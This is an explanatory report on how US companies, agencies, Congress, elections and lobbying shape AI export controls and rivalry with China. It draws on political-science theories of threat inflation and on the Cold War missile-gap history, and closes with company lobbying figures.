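# How US domestic politics shapes AI competition with China: companies, agencies, elections and public opinion

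## What is the US–China AI competition, and who makes US policy on it?

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence, and each government treats the other's progress as an economic and military concern. American companies build the most capable models and design the best chips. Chinese companies' models are some months behind, but they cost less and are often free to download. Since October 2022, the US government has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and Beijing has pushed its own firms to replace them with Chinese chips. US policymakers respond to what China does, but they also answer to companies, voters, donors and their own departments.

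### Several races under one name

American politicians usually call the competition a race. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, says the word "flattens everything" (*Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, Brookings podcast, 2026). The two countries often have different goals. American labs want artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do any mental task a person can. Chinese policymakers mostly want AI used in factories, hospitals and government offices, as Chan told a House committee in April (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, 2026).

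The US–China AI competition includes at least five contests. One is over model quality, meaning who has frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). Another is over compute, the processing power companies need to train and run those models, which comes mostly from specialised chips. The United States leads in both.

It is harder to say which country leads in wider use, because China is ahead in downloads but far behind in revenue. In *Two Loops*, written for a commission that advises Congress on China, Luong (2026) counted over 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. But China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The contest for foreign markets overlaps with the one over wider use but also includes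 chips and cloud services, which Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent now sell in emerging economies.

No public measure compares how the two countries' militaries use AI. Chan told the committee that China's military and security agencies have long sought AI for both defence and attack, but chatbot benchmark scores are poor evidence of which army has deployed working systems.

*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compares China with the "G7+", a group of rich democracies, across the whole AI supply chain. It rates China dominant in critical raw materials and connected devices and ahead in energy. It rates the G7+ dominant in chips, cloud infrastructure and applications, and rates the two sides even on AI models. The comparison makes the United States look slightly stronger than it is, since some of the crucial chipmaking machines are Dutch and many of the chips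 come from Taiwan.

Confusing these contests leads people to use a number from one to settle an argument about another. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by Qian, gives electricity as an example. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but it is short of the advanced chips that the extra power would run. Qian also asked people in Washington how large a US lead would be large enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

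### Where the two countries stand in late 2026

Epoch AI, a research group that combines many test scores into one index, has the longest record of model quality. In its data, which end in December 2025, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI 2026), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind in April 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model from June performed about as well as an American model from the previous December.

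A single release is poor evidence that the gap between American and Chinese models is growing or shrinking. The gap seemed to vanish in July, when the Beijing startup Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The model ranked third in the world that month. By mid-September it was ninth because American companies had released newer models, as The Korea Times reported in *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind their competitors.

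By contrast, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the gap between the top American and Chinese models as having "closed almost completely". Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of test. In CAISI's own results, the Chinese GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a private test that requires a model to rebuild a software tool in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Tests on which every good model scores near the maximum hide the gap. The harder, unpublished test is the better guide to the frontier, so a lag of six to eight months looks like the sounder estimate.

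This estimate of the US lead may even be too small. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the lead because counting from public release dates ignores the months in which Anthropic and OpenAI keep their strongest models in-house.

The compute gap is much wider. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* put the capacity of Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of that of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The Horinger figure comes from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which gives the site the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That number is inexact because it was inferred partly from satellite images of cooling equipment. For the two countries as a whole, Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio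 of roughly seven to one. ChinaTalk cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that the ratio between the top labs of each country is about 16 to one.

Chinese labs are closer to US labs than their shortage of compute would suggest. On past trends, a 16-fold advantage in compute should put US labs about 13 months ahead. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, closes about half of that gap, though the evidence for this is thin. Chan gives more credit to engineering advances by Chinese labs, and also mentions smuggled chips and computers rented abroad. Smuggled chips alone may account for about a third of China's total compute through 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimate, but the range is very wide. Much of the gap therefore depends on what US officials permit and what they can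 enforce.

### Who holds the levers

| Lever | Who holds it | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Commerce, with State, the Pentagon and Energy | Forbid or license sales of chips and chipmaking tools |
| Investment rules and sanctions | Treasury | Restrict US money going into Chinese AI firms |
| AI regulation | Congress, the states, the president by executive order | Set or block safety rules for developers |
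| Military procurement | The Pentagon, with money from Congress | Decide which AI systems the armed forces buy |
| Diplomacy | The president, State, Treasury | Negotiate on trade, technology and AI safety |

Export controls forbid the sale of certain goods or technologies abroad, or require a government licence for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Commerce is an odd place for this work because its other duties include promoting American exports. The department also houses CAISI, which measures the gap with China and, by its own description, is industry's main point of contact in government for AI testing. Those two roles could conflict, but CAISI's figures roughly match Epoch AI's, which is some reassurance.

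The president oversees all of this, and a 2018 law gives the president broad authority over export controls. White House advisers on AI, trade and national security can influence decisions without having formal power over them. The intelligence agencies supply the assessments that everyone else uses to argue about policy, and they sometimes make public statements too. In September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency jointly accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models.

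Congress writes the statutes and controls the money. It often works through the defence bill (the National Defense Authorization Act, or NDAA), to which members attach unrelated measures because it passes every year. The states matter most for safety rules. California and New York have laws on frontier AI, and in May 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic backed a similar bill in Illinois, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*. The Trump administration and the leading AI companies have pressed for a single federal standard, which could override the state laws (known as pre-emption).

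These responsibilities overlap. For example, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that same month that the United States and China would set up some kind of protocol on AI safety.

### How a company gets an export licence

A 1995 executive order and Commerce's export regulations set out the steps for reviewing an export license application. The rules allow at most 90 days, not counting some delays, such as the time an exporter takes to answer questions.

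1. The exporter applies to BIS, naming the item, the buyer and the intended use.
2. Within nine days BIS returns the application, asks for more information, or sends it to the State Department, the Pentagon and the Energy Department.
3. Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. If one stays silent, BIS treats that as no objection.
4. If the departments agree, BIS acts on their view. If they disagree, the case goes to an Operating Committee of officials from all four departments. There is no vote here: the chair, whom Commerce appoints, hears the others and decides.
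5. A department that objects has five days to appeal to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, where assistant secretaries decide by majority vote.
6. The next appeal goes to the Export Administration Review Board, made up of the cabinet secretaries with the Commerce secretary in the chair. They too vote by majority, and a department that loses can take the case to the president.

Commerce decides alone at the first contested stage of this process, so a department that wants to stop a sale has to use political capital to appeal, and a senior political appointee has to sign the appeal. BIS also influences the outcome before any application arrives, because it writes the rules on whether officials start from a presumption of denial or judge case by case. Changing that standard can open or close a market worth billions of dollars. A president can also settle the matter in advance, as Trump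 did with several of the chip-export decisions of 2025 and 2026.

### How a firm gets on the Entity List

The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive specified US goods. The End-User Review Committee controls the list, and its members are Commerce, State, the Pentagon, Energy and, where appropriate, Treasury. Any member can propose an organisation for the list. An organisation can be listed if specific facts give reasonable cause to believe that it has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so.

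The members normally vote within 30 days. Adding a firm to the list takes a simple majority, but removing it takes a unanimous vote. One department can therefore keep a firm on the list when all the others want it removed, unless they appeal through the same two committees and finally to the president. The firm takes no part in these decisions, though it can ask to be removed once it is listed. In the meantime, its American suppliers often face a presumption of denial when they apply for export licenses.

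A listing does not necessarily stop a company from developing leading AI models. Commerce added Z.ai, then called Zhipu, to the Entity List in January 2025. Seventeen months later, the company released GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged to be probably the most capable open-weight model then available, meaning one that anyone can download and run.

### From the first chip controls to December 2026

- October 2022: The Biden administration restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them.
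- October 2023: Commerce tightens those rules.
- January 2025: DeepSeek releases its R1 model, and Nvidia loses almost $600 billion in market value in a day.
- May 2025: The Trump administration drops a Biden rule that would have limited AI chip exports worldwide.
- April to August 2025: The administration halts sales to China of Nvidia's H20 chip, then lets them resume.
- July 2025: The White House publishes its AI Action Plan, under the title "Winning the Race".
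- December 2025: Trump announces that Nvidia may sell China the stronger H200 chip, and signs an order against state AI laws.
- May 2026: Trump travels to China for a summit.
- July 2026: Moonshot releases Kimi K3.
- September 2026: US agencies accuse Chinese developers of large-scale distillation.
- November 2026: Commerce tightens its rules on renting computing power to Chinese companies.

US policy changed direction several times while the measured gap in quality between US and Chinese models stayed within a fairly narrow range, so something besides the gap must have caused the changes.

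### Domestic drivers and avoidable risk

A domestic driver is pressure from a country's own companies, agencies, elections or public opinion that shapes its policy towards a rival. Examples include Nvidia's wish to sell chips in China and a senator's fear of looking soft on Beijing. An avoidable risk is a danger created by a policy that was not necessary on a sober assessment of the security situation.

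A domestic driver does not always produce an avoidable risk. Suppose an AI developer lobbies for tighter chip controls because they would hold back its Chinese competitors. The policy is still sound if an official with the same intelligence reports and nothing to gain would have tightened the controls anyway. Domestic pressure can also do harm by pushing policy towards accommodating China. Three million H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. If a government approved such a sale mainly to please the seller, and the chips then strengthened the Chinese military, that too would be an avoidable risk. Officials can also create avoidable risks without any lobbying, by misreading what the other side is doing.

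The phrase "soberly assessed" makes the definition hard to apply. An official who thinks China has already caught up and one who thinks it is seven months behind will disagree about what security requires, even if donors influence neither of them.

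## How can politics at home make a rivalry more dangerous?

Domestic politics makes a rivalry more dangerous when it pushes a government into policies that leave its own country less safe. Political scientists have studied this for more than half a century, mostly with the Cold War and the two world wars in mind. Their explanations differ mainly on who pushes governments into such policies.

In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser (2004) judges a military build-up by whether the state's situation requires it. If it does, building more weapons is the state's best policy, even if the build-up provokes a war. If the build-up fits the situation badly, which Glaser calls suboptimal arming, it reduces the state's own security and makes war unnecessarily likely. Avoidable risk applies the same idea to any policy, whatever the motives behind it.

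### Why small groups often win

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small group can beat a large one in politics. Some goods, such as clean air and national defence, benefit everybody, including people who did nothing to provide them. Each person is therefore tempted to leave the work to others, which makes large groups harder to organise than small ones whose members each stand to gain a lot. A taxpayer who loses a few dollars a year to an unnecessary weapon has little reason to read about it, but the firm that builds it can afford a full-time lobbyist.

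In a chapter for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Benjamin Friedman applied this argument to foreign threats. On this account, a government's response to a danger depends on who would gain from the response and who would pay for it.

| | Many people each pay a little | A few people pay a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **A few people gain a lot** | Expensive, aggressive response | Open argument and a more balanced response |
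| **Many people each gain a little** | Indifference | Little response |

This logic does not always favour hawks. Export controls cost a handful of chip companies a lot of money, so those companies have good reason to organise against the controls.

Small groups can sway security policy especially easily because ordinary people cannot check the facts. Hardly anyone can count another country's missiles, so most of what the public hears comes from the government or from analysts with ties to it. But people learn more when they have more at stake. Americans who were likely to be drafted for Vietnam, for example, became better informed about the war and more likely to oppose it.

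Optimists about democracy reply that interest groups correct each other's exaggerations. If the Army exaggerates a threat to get more soldiers, the Air Force has a reason to dispute the claim, because the money might come out of its own budget. Friedman's Cato Institute chapter suggests that this works best when money is short. When the defence budget is growing, members of Congress rarely challenge the threat claims that justify spending in a colleague's district.

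### Bargains inside government and abroad

In *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, the political scientist Graham Allison argued that it can be misleading to ask what "the United States" wanted. Officials with different duties, information and powers bargain with each other, and the resulting policy may be one that none of them would have chosen alone. This view is called bureaucratic politics, and its slogan is "where you stand depends on where you sit." It suggests that a rivalry can go wrong when a foreign government assumes a single mind is in charge and mistakes a clumsy compromise between departments for a deliberate plan.

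Another political scientist, Stephen Krasner, objected in 1972 that blaming the bureaucracy understates presidents' responsibility, because presidents choose many of these officials and can overrule them.

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), Robert Putnam described leaders as playing a two-level game, in which they bargain with another government and, at the same time, with legislators, parties and interest groups at home. Each country has a "win-set", meaning all the deals that could get enough support at home. The two governments can agree only on a deal that is in both.

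A small win-set may help a president get better terms, because the president can truthfully tell the other side that the Senate would never accept a proposal. But it also makes the talks more likely to fail. Politicians who call every concession a surrender shrink their own country's win-set and may rule out a deal that would have made both countries safer.

Domestic politics can also help countries reach a deal. Putnam's main example was the Bonn summit of 1978, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise. In each country, a faction that already wanted the policy used the foreign pressure to get it.

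Jack Snyder's *Myths of Empire* (1991) explains how a country can end up with more enemies than any of its leaders wanted. Groups with different aims form a coalition and support each other's projects, a practice known as logrolling. Before 1914, German landowners got tariffs on grain, which angered Russia. The navy and heavy industry got a battle fleet, which alarmed Britain, and the army got plans for a rapid attack on France. Together, these projects helped unite the three great powers against Germany.

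The coalition also had to justify all this to the public, so its members argued that expansion was the way to be secure, and some came to believe it. Snyder thought democracies were less prone to this because the voters who pay for such projects can remove the people responsible.

### Threat inflation and threat emphasis

These bargains often need public support, and appealing to fear is a quick way to get it. *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics* (Rosenberg, 2025) distinguishes threat inflation, which is knowingly exaggerating a danger to persuade people, from threat emphasis, which is stressing a danger the speaker believes is grave. The two can sound identical, and an outsider usually cannot tell them apart without knowing what the speaker believes.

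Friedman's Cato Institute chapter uses a looser definition, which also covers true but misleading warnings. Its example is telling someone on a beginners' ski slope in New Hampshire about avalanche deaths in the Canadian Rockies. The stricter definition is fairer to people who are honestly mistaken, but accusations based on it are harder to prove.

Rosenberg lists five possible benefits of appealing to fear. It can unite the public, win support for measures against the threat, help pass other policies, bring in votes, and show resolve to allies and enemies. For example, the Eisenhower administration used the shock of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, to pass a large education bill, which it named the National Defense Education Act. In 2018, Representative Ted Yoho, who had first run for Congress to get rid of foreign aid, supported a new agency to finance development abroad because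 it would compete with China.

Rosenberg also lists five costs:

- **Unity may be brief.** One study found that a president's boost in approval after a foreign threat can fade within a week or two.
- **Suspicion spreads to people at home.** The US government interned Japanese Americans during the Second World War.
- **Other goals lose out.** Civil rights campaigners could argue that legal segregation helped Soviet propaganda, but opponents could paint their economic demands as close to communism.
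- **Foreign governments react.** Allies who do not share the fear may pull away, and a rival may arm in response to threatening talk.
- **Leaders get trapped.** A president who has raised the alarm looks weak when trying to lower it.

Harry Truman fell into this trap in 1947, when he described communism as a global threat to win money for Greece and Turkey. Republicans then asked why he was not doing more against the communists in China. Truman thought aid to the Chinese Nationalists would be "pouring money down a rat hole", but he approved it in 1948 to protect his plans for rebuilding Europe. This resembles the trades that Snyder described, except that Truman's own speech had strengthened the Republicans' bargaining position.

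Rosenberg thinks politicians should never inflate a threat, but warns that even sincerely emphasizing one can get out of control, because opponents can use the same fear for their own purposes.

### An invented example: shading an estimate without lying

Rosenberg observes that politicians and officials often face worse consequences for underestimating a threat than for overestimating it. The invented example below shows how this could distort an official's report even if nobody lies.

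Suppose an official must tell the president how many months Chinese AI models are behind American ones. The best estimate from the evidence is 8 months, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 3 months, so there is about a two-in-three chance that the true lag is between 5 and 11 months. For each month of error, the official expects nine times as much blame for understating the threat as for overstating it.

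The official begins at 8 months and considers reporting a slightly shorter lag, which makes China look more threatening. Let *p* be the chance that the real threat is worse than the reported one. A small step towards alarm saves 9 units of blame with probability *p*, and costs 1 unit with probability 1 − *p*. The official should keep going until the two are equal:

9*p* = 1 − *p*, so *p* = 0.1

The official therefore protects their career best by reporting the 90th percentile of the possible threat. A shorter lag means a greater threat, so they report the 10th percentile of the lag, which is 8 − (1.28 × 3) ≈ 4.2 months, and advise the president to plan for about 4 months. The official has not lied, because this figure is within the range of the evidence, but it is about half the best estimate of 8 months.

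The shading can build up. If a second official mistakes 4.2 months for the central estimate and shades it the same way, the estimated lag shrinks to about 0.3 months and China seems to have caught up.

Better evidence reduces the problem. With a standard deviation of 1 month instead of 3, the first official would report about 6.7 months.

The direction also depends on who assigns the blame. If a president wanted a trade deal and punished alarm nine times as heavily as complacency, the official would report almost 12 months. Politicians are sometimes punished for raising an alarm. In 2012, Barack Obama mocked Mitt Romney for calling Russia the main geopolitical threat to the United States, and Romney suffered for it. His warning looked more justified after Russia invaded Ukraine.

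Planning for a bad case can be sensible. If underestimating China would do the country nine times as much harm as overestimating it, then 4 months is the right figure to plan around. This becomes dangerous when the ratio reflects harm to the official's career instead of harm to the country, or when the president takes a cautious figure for the most likely one.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was building a large lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could carry nuclear warheads to the United States. This supposed lead, called the missile gap, is an unusually good case for testing these theories because the US government has declassified many of the intelligence estimates.

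The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik that October. American forecasts of the Soviet ICBM force jumped, then fell for nearly four years. The figures below come from two CIA documents, *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) and *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs ready to launch around mid-1961 |
|---|---|
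| December 1957 | As many as 500 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 |
| August 1960 | Air Force 200, CIA 150, Army and Navy 50 |
| May 1961 | 50–100 (CIA only) |
| September 1961 | 10–25 |

Part of the problem was that critics compared how many missiles the Soviets could build with how many the United States planned to build. The early forecasts described what the Soviets could build, as Greg Thielmann, a former intelligence official, explains in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The Pentagon did not begin to give Congress a forecast of what the Soviets would probably do until January 1960.

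The analysts also had very little evidence. In the August 1960 estimate, which appears in the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, they admitted having no direct evidence of how fast the Soviets were making ICBMs. They could not positively identify any operational launch site outside the test range.

The agencies disagreed about what the failure to find missiles meant. Most analysts thought that Soviet secrecy could explain it. The Army's intelligence chief dissented, arguing that the failure was itself evidence and that ignoring it led to "unrealistic over-estimation". The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented in favor of a higher estimate, arguing that Soviet leaders would want enough missiles to dictate to the United States or destroy it. The Air Force favored a forecast of 700 launchers for mid-1963, the CIA director 400, and the Army and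 Navy 200.

#### Who gained from the forecasts?

The Air Force had the clearest interest in a high estimate of Soviet missiles, because more Soviet missiles meant more targets and more American bombers and missiles to hit them. A chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan, reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, describes how officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and missiles, showed photographs meant to prove that the Soviets were hiding ICBMs in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

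The Army and Navy also had interests at stake, because they competed with the Air Force for money. Their low estimates of Soviet missiles implied that there was no gap, and the Navy was about to deploy missile submarines that a Soviet strike could hardly reach. Their estimates were closer to the truth, but that does not show that they were less self-interested than the Air Force.

Budget rivalry helps explain why the Air Force estimated 200 Soviet ICBMs and the Army and Navy estimated 50, but not why all of the estimates were far too high. They were too high mainly because the Soviets were secretive and the services guessed wrong about Soviet plans. The first Soviet ICBM was so cumbersome that Moscow decided to deploy only a few and wait for a better one.

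Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake by boasting that factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He later told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power, as Thielmann recounts for the Arms Control Association.

Independent experts did little to correct the missile estimates, because they depended on the same sources. Analysts at RAND, a research organisation funded by the Air Force, received intelligence estimates only from the Air Force. They thought it was cautious to test their conclusions against an attack by 150 or 250 missiles. According to Kaplan, they could not have known that some agencies predicted only 50.

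#### The 1960 election

The missile gap gave Democrats a way to attack President Eisenhower's record on defence. Senator Stuart Symington, who relied on Air Force figures, told Eisenhower in 1958 that the intelligence agencies were misleading him. Eisenhower had reason to doubt the gap, because an aide who looked into an earlier "bomber gap" had found that analysts had assumed the existence of a Soviet factory that was never built. But Eisenhower could not reveal that American U-2 spy planes were photographing the Soviet Union, so it was hard to answer his critics.

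John F. Kennedy made the missile gap part of his presidential campaign. In October 1960, he said on television that the Soviets would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. Day's *Of myths and missiles* shows that the CIA director had briefed him on Soviet missiles on 23 July, though people sometimes excuse Kennedy on the grounds that he had not seen the intelligence. When Kennedy asked how the American programme compared, the director told him to ask the Defense Department.

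The briefing does not prove that Kennedy was lying. The official estimate at the time was still at least 140 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, and the Air Force could argue that more were hidden in unphotographed areas. Kennedy chose the most alarming of several official views. That may have been opportunistic, but the evidence does not show that it was threat inflation in the strict sense.

#### How the gap disappeared

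In August 1960, an American spy satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined, according to Bird and Bird. Over the next year, satellites covered more and more of the suspected sites and found almost no ICBMs. A Soviet colonel spying for the West also reported that Khrushchev was bluffing.

Daniel Ellsberg, a former RAND analyst, wrote that the 1961 estimate had found exactly four Soviet ICBMs, against about forty American ones. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* repeats this claim. The ratio is about right, but the September 1961 estimate gave a range of 10 to 25 launchers. Analysts then lowered the figure, and a later estimate published by the State Department put the first type of Soviet ICBM at four launchers in one complex. The gap had favoured America, probably since 1959.

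The Air Force still disagreed. Its intelligence chief insisted that the Soviets had about 50 launchers, according to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which contains the September estimate.

After the Soviet launches of 1957, the United States began or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article argues that this sprint hastened the day when a president would have only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. That probably puts too much blame on the mistaken belief in a missile gap, since both countries were already developing ICBMs. More plausibly, the false alarm made the American build-up faster than it needed to be.

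Accurate intelligence also strengthened the United States. It exposed Khrushchev's bluff during the Berlin crisis of 1961, when a belief in Soviet superiority might have led Washington to make concessions.

RAND's *Beyond the 'Mine Shaft Gap'* (2023) notes that some Americans now worry about similar gaps with China, including an "artificial intelligence gap". The comparison is limited because China's AI models are much easier to test than Soviet missiles were to count.

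### The realist reply

Realists, who explain foreign policy mainly by the distribution of power between states, think accounts like these give domestic politics too much credit. The realist Kenneth Waltz argued that states have no higher authority to protect them, so each must worry about the strength of the others. Shifts in power make that worry worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that analysts since the ancient Greek historian Thucydides have seen uneven growth as a cause of war. On this view, the United States and China would be rivals even without corporate lobbying or senators' fear of losing elections.

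Realism explains well why rivalries exist, but it is less helpful in explaining particular policies. The Soviet threat was real in 1960, but it does not explain why the Air Force expected four times as many Soviet missiles as the Army did. Friedman also uses realism, but to argue that domestic interests have more room to shape what the United States does, because a rich and distant country can survive more foolish policies than a country in constant danger.

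The harm done by exaggerating a threat depends partly on the rival. *Fear Factor* (Glaser, 2024) distinguishes greedy states from insecure ones. The usual advice is to deter a greedy state with military strength. An insecure state may see the same strength as a threat and arm itself in response, which is known as the security dilemma. Overestimating the threat may only waste money if the rival is greedy, but it can help create the hostility people feared if the rival is insecure.

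Governments also underestimate threats. In July 1949, the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested their first one the next month. Wohlstetter (1974) argued that, for far longer than the three years or so of the missile gap, the United States underestimated how many missiles and bombers the Soviets would deploy. Wohlstetter was defending his own record, since he had written an influential 1959 article about the vulnerability of American forces. Even so, his argument is a reason not to assume that the lowest estimate is always the most honest.

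American politicians had been arguing about Soviet intercontinental missiles, but the estimate that ended the missile gap also confirmed a serious danger from medium-range ones. It put the number of Soviet launchers for these missiles at 250 to 300, most of them within reach of NATO targets in Europe.

A reasonable alarm can also turn out to be false. Many of the scientists who pressed for an American atomic bomb feared that Nazi Germany would build one first. Hitler decided against an all-out effort in June 1942, but the Americans did not know that. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article warns about imaginary races, but it says the Americans were right to go ahead in 1942 on the information they had. By the same standard, the fear of Soviet missiles in late 1957 was much easier to defend than the Air Force's figure of 50 in September 1961, after satellites had photographed more than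 half of the most likely sites.

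## Which companies want what from US policy on China?

American technology companies disagree about China mainly because they sell different things. Nvidia wants Chinese customers for its chips, while Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs that would use them. The table below shows where the main groups stand.

| Group | What it sells | Effect of tighter controls | What it has asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
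| Chip designers (Nvidia, AMD) | AI chips | Lose Chinese sales | Permission to sell China better chips |
| Cloud companies (Microsoft, Amazon) | Rented computing power | Face less competition for chips, but may lose business abroad | Priority for American chip buyers |
| Model developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta) | AI models, plus cloud services or advertising | Face weaker Chinese competitors | Varies: Anthropic wants strict controls |
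| Toolmakers (ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials) | Machines that make chips | Lose a very large market | Fewer limits, or the same limits for foreign competitors |
| Defence technology firms (Palantir, Anduril) | Military software and drones | Lose little | More and faster Pentagon purchases |
| Venture investors (Andreessen Horowitz) | Money for startups | Depends on what they own | Light regulation of AI |

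### Chip sellers and chip buyers

Nvidia earned about $17 billion in China in its 2025 financial year, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has estimated the potential market at $50 billion. The company argues that selling to China keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology, and that a ban would give the market to Huawei.

The trade lawyer Thomas Howell made a fuller version of this case in *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He argues that controls push China to design American parts out of its products, after which US rules no longer reach them. He says controls also make American companies spend their effort designing weaker chips for export, which he calls "innovation in reverse".

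Microsoft and Amazon buy large numbers of Nvidia's chips, so they benefit when fewer go to China. In 2025 both supported the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have made chip companies serve American customers before Chinese ones. Nvidia fought the bill, and Congress left it out of that year's defence bill (The Straits Times, *Nvidia scores lobbying win as US Congress rejects chip export bill*). Howell called the bill protectionism because it also covered older chips that posed no threat to security. He had a point, since one of the supporters' arguments was that the bill would ease shortages for American buyers.

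Cloud companies are less enthusiastic about controls on their own business. In early 2025 Microsoft campaigned against the Biden administration's worldwide limits on AI chip exports, which would have restricted the data centers it could build in many countries. Microsoft therefore wanted limits on its supplier's foreign sales but not on its own foreign data centers. There is a security argument for this combination, because the Biden rule covered many friendly countries, but it is also the most profitable one for Microsoft.

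### Developers of AI models

Anthropic has been the most outspoken supporter of chip controls among AI developers. In April 2025 it supported the Biden rule and asked the government to tighten parts of it. In January 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Anthropic does not offer its models in China, so it does not lose customers there because of chip controls. The controls also hold back cheaper competitors such as DeepSeek and Moonshot.

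OpenAI has much the same commercial interest in controls but has focused more on spreading American AI abroad and avoiding regulation at home. In March 2025 it proposed that the government give AI companies relief from regulation in return for their cooperation (Exame, *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA*, 2026).

Google develops models, but it also designs chips and runs a large cloud business. In 2025 it complained that export rules put too heavy a burden on American cloud providers. Meta's reason for caution is that about a tenth of its 2024 revenue came from advertisers in China. It lobbied on AI chip exports in late 2025, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026).

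### Toolmakers, defence firms and investors

In 2024 China accounted for more than a third of sales at three makers of chipmaking machines: ASML of the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron of Japan, and Applied Materials, the largest American toolmaker. If only the US restricts sales of these machines to China, foreign companies can take the orders that American ones have to refuse. American toolmakers have therefore asked for allied governments to impose the same limits, so companies that would prefer no controls can end up lobbying for wider ones. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, argued in 2024 that the restrictions were becoming harder to justify on security grounds.

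Palantir sells data-analysis software to armed forces and intelligence agencies, and Anduril builds drones and other autonomous weapons. Palantir told investors in 2020 that it would not work with the Chinese Communist Party, so it has few Chinese sales to lose. Both firms want the Pentagon to buy more from newer suppliers, and fear of a war with China strengthens their case.

Venture investors' interests depend on what they own. Andreessen Horowitz has invested in the defense company Anduril and in AI developers, so it can gain from higher military spending and from light regulation. Treasury's limits on investment in Chinese AI matter much less to it than to a firm with a large Chinese portfolio.

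### How much do the companies spend?

US law requires companies that employ federal lobbyists to report their spending every quarter. The table gives the totals in millions of dollars.

| Company | 2025 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.3 | almost 6.0 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 16.6 | 5.3 |
| Microsoft | 10.1 | 3.0 |
| Nvidia | 5.0 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic | under 3.5 | 2.0 |

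Most of these figures come from Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics. *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories During First Year* gives the 2025 totals, and *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) gives the 2026 figures. The limit for Anthropic follows from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), which found that the company spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

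DeepLearning.AI's *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Amazon spent $17.9 million on lobbying in 2025 and Alphabet spent $13.1 million. The Alphabet total is well below Issue One's figure, so even these public numbers depend on how they are added up.

Lobbying spending by the specialist AI companies rose again between July and September 2026. Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Over the first nine months of the year, Anthropic's reports total about $5.6 million, Nvidia's $4.7 million and OpenAI's $3.8 million. Meta still spent far more, reporting $5.9 million in the third quarter alone (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

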